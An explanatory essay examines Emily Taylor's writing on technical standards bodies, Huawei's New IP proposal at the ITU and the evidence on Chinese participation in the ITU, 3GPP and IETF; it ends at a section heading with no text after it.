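# Emily Taylor on technical standards bodies and the rivalry between China and the West

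## Emily Taylor and how technical standards are made

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, or lets buyers and regulators judge them by the same measure. A phone bought in Lagos connects to a network in Lisbon because both follow the same mobile standards. Committees of engineers, company staff and officials write these documents, and for decades few outsiders took much interest. That changed after 2019, when the Chinese company Huawei took New IP, its proposed successor to the internet's core protocol, to a United Nations agency. Western governments began to treat standards bodies as a place to compete with China over markets and how networks run. The British lawyer Emily Taylor was among the writers who urged them to do so.

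Taylor came to technical standards through her work on domain names. She tried acting, then retrained in law and litigated trademark and copyright cases in London, as she recalls in auDA's *Leaders of Tech Q&A*, an interview with Australia's domain-name administrator. Chatham House's *Emily Taylor* describes her later career. She was director of legal and policy at Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, from 2000 to 2009, and then chaired a review team for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide. She is now chief executive of Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy whose team advises government on technical standards. She also edits the *Journal of Cyber Policy* and is an associate fellow of Chatham House, a London think tank.

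Most of Taylor's work on standards dates from 2020 and 2021, and she co-wrote the longer pieces. The fullest is Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor's *Standardising the splinternet* (2020), an article in the journal that Taylor edits. Two columns for the magazine World Politics Review followed in 2021, *The West's Wakeup Call on Digital Tech Standards* in early May and *China's 'New IP' Tech Standards Could Hardwire Repression Into the Internet* in June. Caeiro, Jones and Taylor's *Technical Standards and Human Rights*, a draft book chapter, came out that August, and Pollock and Taylor's *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies* (2021) followed in November through Georgetown University. Taylor also gave evidence on a telecoms security bill to a committee of British MPs in January 2021; the transcript is in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2021).

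### Who proposes, who decides and who pays

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states. Its standardisation sector, the ITU-T, drafts standards in study groups, which are standing committees that each cover an area such as security or future networks. Companies can join as "sector members", which lets them submit proposals to any study group and comment on drafts.

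Most drafts go through a fast track introduced in 2001 and described in ITU's *Standards approval*. Once a study group agrees that a text is mature, the secretariat posts it online, and member states and sector members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises more than a typing error, the text becomes a standard. If somebody does, experts revise it and the secretariat usually posts it again for three weeks. A text that still draws objections goes back to a meeting of the study group. The average draft now gets through in two months, whereas approval and publication took about four years until the mid-1990s.

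Governments have the most influence when there is a dispute. Under the fast-track rules, as set out in a working text from ITU (2023), a draft passes if there is unopposed agreement at the meeting or, failing that, if no more than one member state present opposes it. A company can object, but only two or more governments can stop a draft. Any one government can also move a text to a slower traditional procedure by declaring that it has policy or regulatory implications. The January 2024 edition of the rules did not change the process, according to a summary from ITU (2024).

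Hoffmann and colleagues write that governments, not industry, hold the decision-making power at the ITU. This is a fair description of how contested texts are decided, but it fits routine ones poorly because they pass if nobody objects in time. A firm or ministry that has stopped following the work in effect agrees to these texts by not objecting.

Following the work costs money. Sector membership of the ITU-T is 31,800 Swiss francs a year, according to the ITU's price list. An associate, who may join one study group, pays 10,600 francs and a university 3,975, with reductions for some smaller firms and for applicants from developing countries. Caeiro and colleagues point out that an applicant also needs its own government's approval. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, notes that the ITU has no separate status for civil society and no staff member dedicated to working with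 it. A human rights group must therefore pay the fee or persuade a national delegation to include it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols, has no members. Anyone may join a mailing list, circulate a draft and argue for it, and participants speak for themselves, not their employers. Working groups decide by "rough consensus", which the chair judges, sometimes after a show of hands or humming. A draft guide from the IETF (2026) repeats the long-standing rule that 51% of a working group is not enough for rough consensus. A steering group then approves the standard. A nominating committee picks the steering group's area directors. No government has a veto. Joining is free, but meetings have a registration fee, and someone, usually an employer, has to cover the travel and working hours.

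The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) develops mobile standards such as 5G. Seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India run it. A company takes part by joining one of the seven, so its costs depend on which one it joins. Equipment makers and network operators submit most of the proposals. Working groups look for consensus. If they can't reach it, they can vote, and a proposal then needs 71% of the votes cast to pass. The partner organisations then publish the results as their own standards.

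Taylor and her co-authors mainly contrast *multilateral* bodies such as the ITU, where governments decide, with *multistakeholder* bodies, where firms, engineers, civil society and governments decide together. The IETF is the usual example of a multistakeholder body. ISO and IEC, which also matter to the argument, are a mixture, because their members are national bodies that send delegations of both officials and companies.

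The distinction between multilateral and multistakeholder bodies is less clear than the terms suggest. Chatham House's *Digital standards are key for protecting democracy* (2021) describes multilateralism as excluding non-state participants, but the ITU-T includes them. Taylor also co-wrote two papers that classify 3GPP differently. Hoffmann and colleagues call it multistakeholder, while Caeiro and colleagues, a year later, call it multilateral. Because companies hold most of the votes in 3GPP, "multistakeholder" is the more accurate of the two, and "industry-led" would be more accurate still.

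### What a state gains from standards

Standards work is slow, and most firms and treasuries find the expense hard to justify. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a state that persists can use this work to gain commercial advantage, justify its own regulation of technology, and build its view of human rights into equipment that other countries will use.

The most obvious benefit of setting a standard is commercial. A company whose design becomes the standard has products ready while its rivals are still redesigning theirs. It may also own patents that the rivals must license, which is why the ITU asks participants to declare relevant patents from the outset. Taylor told the MPs that standards take years to write but also "hang around for many years", so a country that misses the chance to shape one can feel the effect on its industry long afterwards.

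Approval also helps a government defend what it does at home. A requirement that networks record who is using them is easier to justify when a UN agency has published a specification for it. Caeiro and colleagues concede that China could deploy a new network technology domestically and export it without any international standard, given the size of its market and its leverage over the countries where it finances infrastructure. ITU approval still adds legitimacy and legal protection.

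The claim about values is the most ambitious of the three. Taylor said in the same evidence that standards carry, "by accident or design", the attitudes and world view of the engineers who write them, and she credited the scholar Laura DeNardis, among others, with the point that technology is not neutral. The internet is an example. Its designers wanted to keep the standards light and compatible, so they built a simple network that forwards packets of data without regard to their contents and leaves the complex processing to devices at the edges. This also made it harder for a network operator to sort traffic by what people were saying. The IETF's more recent preference for encrypting everything is also political. It protects privacy and hinders censors, and Hoffmann and colleagues accept that it could also leave more data with a shrinking number of Western companies.

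Researchers at the Atlantic Council were less worried. For a study published in October 2021, they interviewed standards experts and concluded that the bodies are built to choose on merit and have withstood government pressure before. This conclusion addresses the fear of capture better than it addresses Taylor's point about values, because engineers who judge honestly on merit still have to decide whether merit means speed, privacy or an operator's ability to manage traffic.

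A harder problem for her is how much a standard constrains the people who deploy it. China built the Great Firewall, its online censorship system, on the same open protocols everyone else uses. Caeiro and colleagues call the firewall a patchwork, and argue that controls designed into the network would be more sophisticated and yield more data. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of standards a matter of degree. They make some uses of a network easier and others more awkward, and a determined government can work around them.

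### Taylor's criticism of the Western side

China gained influence in these bodies partly because, as Pollock and Taylor put it, "there was room for them to do so". After the financial crash of 2008, Western companies cut spending they thought inessential, and sending staff to standards meetings was an obvious thing to cut. Western governments preferred to leave standards to industry, which had limited reason to attend the ITU, a UN agency where it had limited say. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the number of ITU-T sector members fell from 650 to 188 over about twenty years. This is good evidence of a retreat from the ITU, but Pollock and Taylor offer no numbers to show how much the crash contributed.

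William Webb, an engineer who has run a standards body, gave evidence alongside Taylor and agreed with her account. He added that companies shape standards through the working papers they write, so a government that wants influence would have to hire a great many people to write papers, or help large companies to do so.

Taylor is more critical of the engineers. In her May 2021 column for World Politics Review, she calls standards a "closed and unwelcoming world", full of unexplained acronyms and of racist and misogynist jokes that pass as April Fool's humour. Pollock and Taylor make the same complaint more formally, saying that one group, "male, Western engineers", has written the standards, which is arguably why their effects on society have not always had enough attention. They add that some IETF participants distrust governments and dislike the new political interest in their work.

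Anyone may take part in the IETF, yet Pollock and Taylor find that participants come overwhelmingly from North America and Europe. This is awkward for Taylor's preference for the multistakeholder model. It also lends some substance to a complaint that Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to China, that Western institutions run the internet and leave newcomers out. Taylor wants to broaden participation in the existing bodies, and does not think the complaint justifies moving their work to the ITU.

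### Does an ITU standard protect equipment from a ban?

The claim about legal protection is the most specific part of the argument and the easiest to check. Hoffmann and colleagues write that technologies that comply with the multilateral bodies' standards are "legally prevented from being barred in international trade". Pollock and Taylor write that if the ITU had approved New IP, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would have made it "unlawful to ban" equipment built to it.

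The rules in question are in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and they are much narrower. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard where one exists, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective. Article 2.2 lists national security as one such objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves one of the listed objectives and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another state can still challenge the regulation, but it must rebut that presumption.

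The presumption therefore protects the government that writes the import rule. It does not give exporters a right of entry for products that meet the standard. Exporters benefit only indirectly, because a country that wants to impose a conflicting technical requirement should be ready to explain why the international standard is unsuitable.

Caeiro and colleagues describe the agreement much more accurately. They cite the words "rebuttably presumed" in a note and acknowledge that the agreement allows exceptions. They object that the listed reasons for setting a standard aside do not include threats to human rights. That is correct, although the list in Article 2.2 is open-ended and a government could try to argue that such threats qualify. But they also call ITU approval a "green card" for exports, which overstates the provisions they cite. Pollock and Taylor's paper, published three months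 later, again describes the agreement without qualifications.

Governments have barred such equipment anyway. Australia effectively shut Huawei out of its 5G networks in August 2018, two years before the splinternet article appeared. In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Huawei builds to 3GPP's specifications, which the ITU's radio sector has recognised as a global 5G standard. Compliance did not help Huawei because both governments objected to it as a supplier and did not claim that its equipment failed to meet a standard. The bans do not settle the legal question, since a state can breach a trade rule without consequence, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a standard keeps a product on the market.

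Taylor regretted the British decision. When an MP asked her about it, she called it inevitable after American sanctions on semiconductor chips, but said she would have preferred to keep the older approach, which treated every network as potentially vulnerable and relied on evidence. Earlier in the session, she had warned that rules based on a supplier's nationality risk discrimination. She did not suggest that WTO law was an obstacle.

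The remaining trade-law advantage mainly applies where a government wants the technology. That government can write the ITU standard into its own regulations and benefit from the presumption. Hoffmann and colleagues expect the customers for Chinese network technology to be largely of this kind, states that already favour tight control of the internet. A government that wants to keep the equipment out will find it harder to object on technical grounds, but can still object on security grounds.

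## Huawei's New IP proposal at the ITU

The ITU did not approve New IP, so the proposal never tested those trade rules. In September 2019 Huawei asked the ITU-T to start work on a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules networks use to address and forward packets of data. Fifteen months later a study group rejected the request. Nobody had written a draft standard by then, which is one reason accounts of what New IP would have done differ so much.

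### From the first proposal to the refusal

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Huawei began promoting New IP at the ITU in 2018 under another name, "decentralized internet infrastructure". Huawei argued that the existing internet had "fundamental problems" with hacking, centralisation and bias. That July the ITU-T set up a focus group called Network 2030, with a chair from Huawei, to work out what future networks would need. A focus group is open to non-members and cannot agree standards, but it tests whether a new area has enough support for formal work.

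In September 2019, Huawei submitted a paper to the advisory group that helps steer the ITU-T. The paper used the name New IP and asked for a long-term plan in which the ITU-T would guide a top-down design of the future network. Huawei presented the idea to the Network 2030 group in October, and a side meeting followed at the IETF's November conference. Hoffmann and colleagues took the side meeting as a sign that Huawei wanted to bring the work to the IETF eventually, or at least to coordinate the ITU-T and the IETF.

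RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, wrote to the advisory group in January 2020 to object, and the IETF did the same in March. Later that month the Financial Times reported that New IP would have a "shut up command" for blocking communications. Caeiro and colleagues list the other objectors, including Britain, Norway, 21 EU member states, the European Commission and the IEEE, an engineers' institute that also writes standards. The trade associations of Europe's telecoms operators and of the mobile industry opposed it too. Their opposition is significant because operators would have had to buy the equipment and would have gained much of the control that worried Taylor and her co-authors.

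Huawei said in September 2020 that it had tested the idea and found it "solid, viable, and feasible". It had already narrowed its request in July, when it relabelled the work "Future Vertical Communication Networks" and described it as a complement to existing protocols for industries such as manufacturing and energy. In December Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, declined to approve the proposed study questions, and its report recorded a "significant number of objections". The fullest account of this stage is *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (2023), by Alex Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, who worked from internal ITU documents.

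### Huawei's case

Today's internet makes a "best effort" to deliver each packet. A router queues packets, forwards them in order of arrival, and may drop some if the queue grows too long, so nobody can guarantee that a packet will arrive by a certain time or at all. Email works well under these conditions, and video has been adapted to them, but Huawei argued that remote surgery, self-driving cars, factory machinery and holograms would not work well. It proposed that each packet carry a "contract" between the header and the contents, specifying how much delay or loss was acceptable for routers to follow. It compared this to a private courier, who charges extra for speed and tracking.

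Huawei also wanted more flexible addresses. The current version of the protocol, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses, which are a burden on small, cheap sensors, and most routing is designed for devices that stay in one place, unlike satellites. New IP would allow addresses of different lengths, which could identify services or content as well as machines. Finally, Huawei wanted better security. The existing protocol does not verify that a packet came from the address it carries, so attackers can flood a website with traffic from forged addresses.

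Huawei said it took New IP to the ITU because bodies such as the IETF were "too slow to keep up with innovation". The complaint had some basis, since the IETF began work on a scheme for guaranteed delivery in 1994 and proposed another in 1998, and neither has spread across the public internet. But Mueller and Yoo doubt that New IP would have done better. They think the main obstacle is commercial, because competing operators would have to agree on prices and let each other see how their networks run, and a contract inside each packet would not change that.

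### One request through two networks

Suppose a woman opens an article on a news site. Her computer asks a domain name server for the site's address, then sends packets whose headers carry that address and her own. Each router reads the destination and passes the packet on. The article is normally encrypted, so her internet provider can see which server she contacted but not what she is reading. If her household shares one public address, the site can't identify her device from that address. Her provider can still match the address to a customer, and the police can ask it to.

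Under New IP, as Caeiro and colleagues read it, the same request would leave a much longer trail. The woman's device, the content and possibly the woman herself would have permanent identifiers. When she looked up the site, a blockchain layer (a shared record that is very hard to alter) would check who owned the address and log the lookup. The headers of her packets would describe their contents, so the network could apply a policy to the article as well as to the server. If the authorities objected to her or to the article, a "shut off" protocol could discard the packets or disconnect her. The log would remain, and in China state-owned bodies would probably control it and could pass it to the police or to the social credit system, which makes some benefits depend on good behaviour.

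The chapter's stated aim is to "infer" how governments might use New IP from descriptions of its component technologies. Its notes cite Huawei's 2019 New IP slides for the shut-off protocol and a 2018 presentation on decentralized infrastructure for the blockchain layer. Mueller and Yoo treat the blockchain work as a separate project, only loosely related to New IP. Neither they nor the chapter cites a Huawei document that describes the whole system.

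Huawei came closest to specifying the security features in a paper it gave to the ITU-T's security study group in March 2020. As Mueller and Yoo describe it, the woman's own network would check that her packets carried a genuine source identifier and add a code to prove it. Routers at the other end would verify the code and discard forgeries. Her packets would also carry an encrypted value derived from an identifier tied to her real identity. Only her provider would hold the key, and the value would change with each flow of traffic so outsiders could not link one visit to the next. If traffic with genuine identifiers flooded the news site, the site's network could ask an "accountability agent" in the sender's network to cut the sender off. The paper does not specify whether the provider could refuse.

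Huawei's paper therefore supports the chapter's claims that a provider could trace traffic to a person and that another network could ask for that person to be disconnected. Mueller and Yoo accept that the shut-off feature is "ripe for abuse". The claim about packet contents is weaker. New IP's address format could have carried the name of a piece of content, but Huawei did not prescribe this, and someone would have had to design it separately. Encryption by the provider would protect the woman from strangers but not from a government that can give the provider orders, which is the case that matters most to Taylor and her co-authors.

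The version for a general audience, World Politics Review's *Internet Tech Standards Are the Next Human Rights Battleground*, omits these qualifications. It describes New IP's pipes as capturing information on everyone who used them and "bypassing encryption mechanisms". A header that describes an article would reveal what someone was reading but would not decrypt anything. The column also attributes the proposal to the Chinese government and does not mention Huawei in its opening account, although Huawei conceived and led the initiative.

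### The human rights argument

Under international law, a state may restrict privacy, expression or assembly only through a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than is necessary and proportionate. Caeiro and colleagues argue that New IP would fail this test on privacy because it would collect data on everybody all the time. They add that people who knew the network was recording them would censor themselves, and that a government could cut off particular protesters, or the sites where they organise, without the anger that follows the shutdown of a whole network. This last argument is the most specific and has the most support in Huawei's own papers, which include a way to cut off a single sender.

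The authors accept that Western governments have also practised mass surveillance, but argue that New IP differs in its purpose, which they take to be controlling behaviour, and in the lack of courts or a free press to restrain it. Both are features of the Chinese state more than of a protocol. The authors also cite the European Court of Human Rights' May 2021 ruling against Britain as a precedent against indiscriminate collection. The judgment was narrower than that, because the court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk but found Britain's safeguards inadequate. Taylor opened her June 2021 column with the same case. She wrote that campaigners had spent years on Big Tech and Western governments but had so far given little attention to technical standards.

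### Would it have split the internet?

Taylor's two co-written papers differ on how far the internet could split. Hoffmann and colleagues described a complete break as the worst case and said the new technologies could divide the internet into "two or 200" separate networks. They added that most experts did not think China wanted two internets that could not communicate, because markets were too closely connected and cutting people off could cause mass unrest. A year later, Caeiro and colleagues wrote that New IP would not be fully compatible with the existing internet, and that two large splinters were the "best case scenario".

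By then there was less reason for alarm. Huawei had stopped presenting New IP as a replacement and now said it would connect industrial networks to the existing internet. It had also argued from the start that the internet was splitting into incompatible networks and that New IP would connect them. There were strong commercial reasons for staying connected, even though the change of emphasis may have been a response to bad publicity. Mueller and Yoo point out that a full break would cut Chinese companies off from foreign customers, and that few countries would buy equipment that could not reach most of the world. If China did adopt an incompatible protocol at home, it would have good reason to build a gateway that translated between the two. The article's more cautious judgement has held up better than the chapter's.

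### Mueller and Yoo's rebuttal

Mueller and Yoo's main objection is that China does not need New IP to control its internet. Since 1996 China has required international traffic to pass through approved gateways run by state-owned companies. Internet providers need a licence and must register customers under their real names, keep records of who used which address, and cut off customers when the authorities say so. New IP's identifiers would add little, because the police would still need the provider to decrypt them. Years earlier, Chinese researchers had also built a system for checking source addresses, and it already ran on an IPv6 network.

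They also think another government could not import this control by buying the equipment. A personal identifier in each packet does little unless providers keep accurate customer records, and blocking content by name fails if people can fetch it from abroad in the ordinary way. ITU approval would not have made anyone adopt New IP either. The ITU-T had backed other network protocols in the 1970s and again in the 1980s and early 1990s, and both sets lost to the protocols the internet uses now.

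Mueller and Yoo think money is at least as plausible a motive. Chinese industrial policy calls for factories linked by fast, reliable and secure networks, and most of New IP's features match part of those plans. Huawei also sells routers, whose profit margins have shrunk as software on cheap general-purpose machines takes over their work. A network that does more for each packet needs more sophisticated routers.

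This explains New IP's emphasis on factories and guaranteed delivery much better than a plan for surveillance does. It is also persuasive about China, where New IP would have improved a system of control that already works. But it answers only part of the case, because Caeiro and colleagues are concerned with what governments could do with the technology. Equipment Huawei designed for profit could still help a government find its critics. The point about other countries is weaker too, because many governments require identification from anyone who buys a SIM card, so some of the records Mueller and Yoo consider necessary already exist. Mueller and Yoo themselves call China's present system "imperfect, expensive", and do not expect its government to stop improving it.

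They are also a little too confident about the ITU. They write that one government's opposition is enough to stop a draft, but under the fast-track procedure it can take two. The need for consensus is also a safeguard only if somebody reads the drafts. New IP's defeat shows that the safeguard can work when a proposal is famous, but it is weaker evidence that it works for obscure ones.

### Did New IP come back in pieces?

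In their August 2021 chapter, Caeiro and colleagues wrote that Chinese delegations had changed tactics after the refusal and would now seek standards for New IP's components one at a time. The delegations would attach practical industrial uses to each so that others would find them harder to dismiss. The examples included ITU-T work on blockchain and a paper on internet addressing submitted to the IETF that July. The chapter also suggested that a pilot had begun on a test network linking 40 Chinese universities, but it did not show that the network used Huawei's design. Caeiro and colleagues expected the next ITU-T assembly, which sets the study groups' work for several years, to show how much support China had. Taylor was still speaking about New IP that December, at a session for Arab countries announced in *Maintaining One Single Global Internet* (2021).

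The pandemic delayed the assembly by more than a year, until March 2022. Study Group 13 had already refused the questions while preparing for the original date, so the assembly did not test New IP as a whole. Some parts of the proposal were still progressing at the ITU, though, and the best evidence for Taylor's prediction comes from Mueller and Yoo, who reject her view of China's motives.

One was a Chinese-led draft on "decentralized trustworthy network infrastructure", which would have used a blockchain to manage the internet's names and addresses. It reached the last comment period of the fast-track procedure in late 2021, but substantive objections from British delegates kept it from passing. It went back to the study group, where Mueller and Yoo expected in 2023 that it would struggle. The draft is the closest match to what the chapter describes, but the same work item already appears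 in a list that Hoffmann and colleagues published in August 2020, before the study group rejected New IP. It was a parallel project that continued after the rejection, so it is poor evidence of a new strategy.

Huawei also took up "IPv6+", a label for a set of additions to IPv6, the existing protocol. Some of these aim at the same guaranteed delivery as New IP, and some critics called IPv6+ a repackaged New IP. Mueller and Yoo disagree, because the additions work with IPv6 and engineers were already developing many of them at the IETF. A group promoting IPv6+ at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, had more than 100 participants when it asked for an extension in 2022. Opponents, reportedly led by the European Commission, had the group closed. That year the IETF set up a working group on checking source addresses, with many Chinese participants. Its work would provide much of what New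 IP's security features were meant to provide, without a new protocol.

Several of New IP's functions returned, so the prediction was partly right. The chapter also warned that the pieces could add up to a parallel internet with "unmatched surveillance capabilities", but there is little sign of that. Much of the later work extends the existing internet, and a good deal of it takes place at the IETF, where Taylor and her co-authors said new internet protocols belonged.

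The next assembly, in October 2024, produced even less that resembled New IP. DNSRF's *WTSA-24* (2024), which Taylor's company, Oxford Information Labs, also published that November, is the main account from her side. It covers the assembly in detail and never mentions New IP. This suggests that nobody was promoting the proposal under that name, though people may still have been working on its components. Supporters of the existing internet did well. The assembly strengthened its recognition of the regional registries that allocate addresses. An attempt to have the move to IPv6 declared inherently insecure and referred to the security study group failed.

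Two other decisions touch on the older argument. The security group's mandate now formally covers object identifiers, which are permanent labels for things on a network. In 2019 Chinese delegates proposed replacing the domain name system with one based on these identifiers. The mandate is not evidence that the proposal is being revived, because object identifiers have many ordinary uses. The assembly also adopted a resolution on the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds. DNSRF warns that people already cite the metaverse as a reason to change how networks route traffic, much as Huawei cited holograms. Member states assigned the advisory group to coordinate this work, so no single study group controls it.

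Voting at the assembly also cast doubt on the fear that governments friendly to China and Russia could outvote the West at the ITU. Russia blocked the nominations of North American and European candidates for study group posts, which forced an unusual vote. Those candidates won every post with an average of 82 of 92 votes, while the Russian candidates won none, averaging 42 of 94.

In September 2025 the internet-policy analyst Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* that New IP had not passed but lingered in the ITU's study groups "like a zombie idea". The article is an opinion piece and identifies no draft or work item, so it does little to confirm the prediction. The 2024 assembly gave the study groups mandates that run until 2028. In the meantime, delegations can go on submitting individual components of New IP, and most of these drafts will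 attract far less attention than the full proposal did.

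## China Standards 2035 and Chinese participation in the ITU, 3GPP and IETF

Taylor saw the New IP proposal as part of a much longer campaign. She told British MPs in January 2021 that the West was seeing the results of a "patient long-term strategy", and that it was "all laid out" in a document called China Standards 2035, according to the TheyWorkForYou transcript. China did have a long-term policy on standards, but China Standards 2035 was the name of a research project, not of a strategy its government had adopted.

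### What China had published by January 2021

China once used standards mainly to protect its own market. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021) describes how, in the 1990s and early 2000s, China tried to keep foreign products out by writing domestic standards that differed from international ones. It also wanted alternatives to expensive foreign patents. According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, later efforts such as WAPI, a Chinese alternative to Wi-Fi, had little success even in China because they barely improved on technology people already used.

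Reforms that began in 2014 let organisations outside government write standards too. The 2018 standards law brought local, regional and national standards into a single national process. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the law's international aims are for Chinese companies and experts to help write international standards, for China to adopt those that suit its conditions, and for China and other countries to recognise each other's standards.

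In the same year, the Standardization Administration of China began China Standards 2035 to study how China's standards system could improve. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, write that the project recommended a stronger role for industry, with the state still guiding the system. Other ministries and local standards offices resisted because they stood to lose power to set standards. The government never fully adopted the recommendations.

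Taylor had described the project more accurately in her 2020 article with Hoffmann and colleagues, as a strategic review due to report on its progress that spring. By January 2021, better evidence for her point was available in the 2018 law and in the Communist Party's November 2020 proposals for the next five-year plan. Pollock and Taylor quote a line from the proposals calling on China to "actively participate" in writing international digital rules and standards. That line states an intention but gives none of the detail that "all laid out" implies.

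In October 2021, nine months after Taylor gave evidence, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national strategy covering standards of every kind. It called for companies to write a larger share of standards, and for more than fifty "standards innovation bases", new research institutes, and prizes and subsidies for standards work. It also called for closer alignment of standards with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

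Much of the strategy concerns Chinese factories. Most countries use standards to make products compatible, whereas China also sets them high to force manufacturers to modernise. China could meet the strategy's best-known target, that 85% of domestic standards should match international ones, either by adopting other countries' standards or by persuading international bodies to adopt its own. Sheehan and colleagues gave the number little weight because officials can interpret loosely what counts as "international" and as a match. By February 2023, Sheehan and Feldgoise considered the target unrealistic for the foreseeable future. The strategy therefore supports Taylor's claim that China treats standards as an instrument of state policy, but it is much weaker evidence that the purpose is to control networks.

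### Counting posts and people

Pollock and Taylor tried to measure how much influence China had gained by early 2021. Their main figures are below.

| Body | What Pollock and Taylor counted | Chinese figure | Comparison they give |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Chair and vice-chair posts, April 2021 | 21 of 66 | US 7.6%, UK 6.1% |
| ITU-T | Groups with a Chinese chair or vice-chair | 10 of 11 | None |
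| ITU-T | Chair and vice-chair posts in "key" study groups | 25 | None |
| ITU-T | Rapporteurs, who lead work on particular questions | 87 | None |
| 3GPP | Working groups with a chair or vice-chair from a Chinese technology company, April 2021 | 13 of 15 | None |
| IETF | People from Huawei and its subsidiary Futurewei at the March 2021 meeting | 72 | Cisco 62, Google 32, Apple 10 |

The figures of 21 and 25 can't both be right if they cover the same kind of post on the same date, because the ITU-T cannot have more Chinese chairs and vice-chairs than the whole ITU. Pollock and Taylor do not explain the difference, but they attribute the 21 posts to China's delegations and the 25 to Chinese nationals, some of whom may have represented somebody else. The dates may also differ, since Taylor had already given MPs the figure of 25 in January. The claim that China held "over 30%" of ITU posts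 depends on the smaller count, so it needs some caution.

The figure of 10 groups out of 11 does not have this problem, but it is less striking than it looks because each study group has several vice-chairs. China had two or more in the groups on future networks, security and the internet of things, and other large countries could also have had somebody in most of the groups. Pollock and Taylor give no equivalent figure for the United States, Japan or South Korea, either here or for their 3GPP count.

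At the IETF, Huawei and Futurewei together sent more people than Cisco, but the meeting was online and therefore cheap to attend. Pollock and Taylor also found that Chinese nationals did not hold a disproportionate number of leadership posts in what they call the IETF's "seven active" working groups. The IETF had more than a hundred working groups, sorted into seven areas, so they probably looked at the areas instead.

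China was less prominent at ISO. By 2021 it took part in 668 of ISO's committees and subcommittees, up from 465 in 2005, and only Britain and Germany took part in more. But Sheehan and Feldgoise report that it ran only 69 of their secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) concluded that Chinese representation was far from disproportionate.

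### Floods of papers and forum shopping

Taylor and her co-authors also accuse Chinese delegates of exploiting procedure. Pollock and Taylor describe delegates who send a working group scores of papers shortly before it meets, when nobody has time to read them all, so that some get through despite other members' doubts. Taylor told the MPs that some working groups received more than 100 papers just before a meeting. Pollock and Taylor also describe delegates who resubmit requests for new work that their peers have rejected.

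All of these accounts come from unnamed sources. Pollock and Taylor say their sources included long-serving ITU participants who spoke on condition of anonymity, and Taylor attributed the figure of 100 to "some people in working groups". Delegates who must keep working with Chinese colleagues have good reason to stay anonymous, but the accounts do not show how many groups had the problem or whether any harmful standard passed because of it. Someone with access to the ITU's records could check, since they show when each paper arrived.

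Another anonymous source said Chinese candidates had gained influence more quietly at ETSI in Europe, by working their way up and standing unopposed for posts that nobody else wanted. This is hardly misconduct, and it fits Taylor's view that China filled the space Western companies had left.

Forum shopping means taking a proposal to the body most likely to accept it, or to several in turn. Hoffmann and colleagues again rely partly on unnamed experts, but they also give a specific example. After the ITU-T had developed a Chinese standard for smart parking, Chinese delegates began a "strikingly similar" project at ISO, where work on a new topic starts unless someone seriously objects. Hoffmann and colleagues saw no reason to duplicate the standard. They also report that Chinese delegates have brought the ITU-T slightly altered versions of technologies from W3C, the body that writes web standards.

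Sheehan and Feldgoise say the Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international body, which would give a company a reason to approach two bodies. They blame these subsidies for a flood of weak papers at the ITU-T. The United States Studies Centre also mentions reports of bonuses for representatives who win posts such as working group chair. Subsidies would explain much of what Taylor's sources saw, even if nobody planned to overwhelm the opposition. Either way, other delegates have to read the papers, and some American companies have left the ITU-T as a result.

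The most serious allegation has better support. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms standards meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal, which Sheehan and Feldgoise call a blatant violation of the rules. Such an instruction is direct evidence of coordination, unlike a late or duplicated paper.

### What a chair or a paper is worth

Pollock and Taylor treat leadership posts at the ITU-T as a "reasonable barometer" of influence, because chairs coordinate the work, judge whether there is consensus and hear the first appeal against a decision. A chair who wanted to help an employer would have more opportunities than a vice-chair, but the counts of leadership posts combine the two.

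Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, find that standards bodies choose chairs mainly for their individual qualifications. Huawei's staff were more likely than others to be appointed, which the paper attributes partly to the company's habit of hiring people with long experience of standards work. Some of the Chinese companies' posts may therefore reflect Huawei's ability to pay for expertise. Engineers hired this way still work for a company with its own interests, and Baron and Kanevskaia warn against letting groups with aligned interests gain too much influence.

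Written contributions are a better guide to who does the work, since nearly every ITU standard begins as one. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?*, collected 49,076 contributions from January 2000 to September 2022. Chinese organisations wrote 35%, South Korean ones 12% and American ones 9%. China's share of each year's contributions was about 4% in 2002, 8% in 2004, 31% in 2010, 33% in 2015 and 55% in 2021.

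China's share nearly quadrupled between 2004 and 2010, then barely moved for five years. Pollock and Taylor write that China stepped up its involvement because of the 2018 law, which may have contributed to the later rise but cannot explain the earlier one. A share can also grow because other countries write less, so the figures are compatible with Taylor's point about Western companies leaving.

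Klotz also shows that a third of Chinese papers, and about half of Huawei's, went to Study Group 15, which deals with optical cables and home and access networks. Such work is ordinary business for a company that sells network equipment. The group on future networks, which considered New IP, was the second main focus of the large Chinese companies and received 30% of the papers from ZTE and China Mobile.

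Klotz counted all submitted papers, whether or not they became standards. If subsidies encouraged companies to submit weak proposals, China's 55% share overstates its influence by an unknown amount. A better test would track which papers were approved and whether anybody built equipment to the resulting standards.

### The Carnegie researchers' objection

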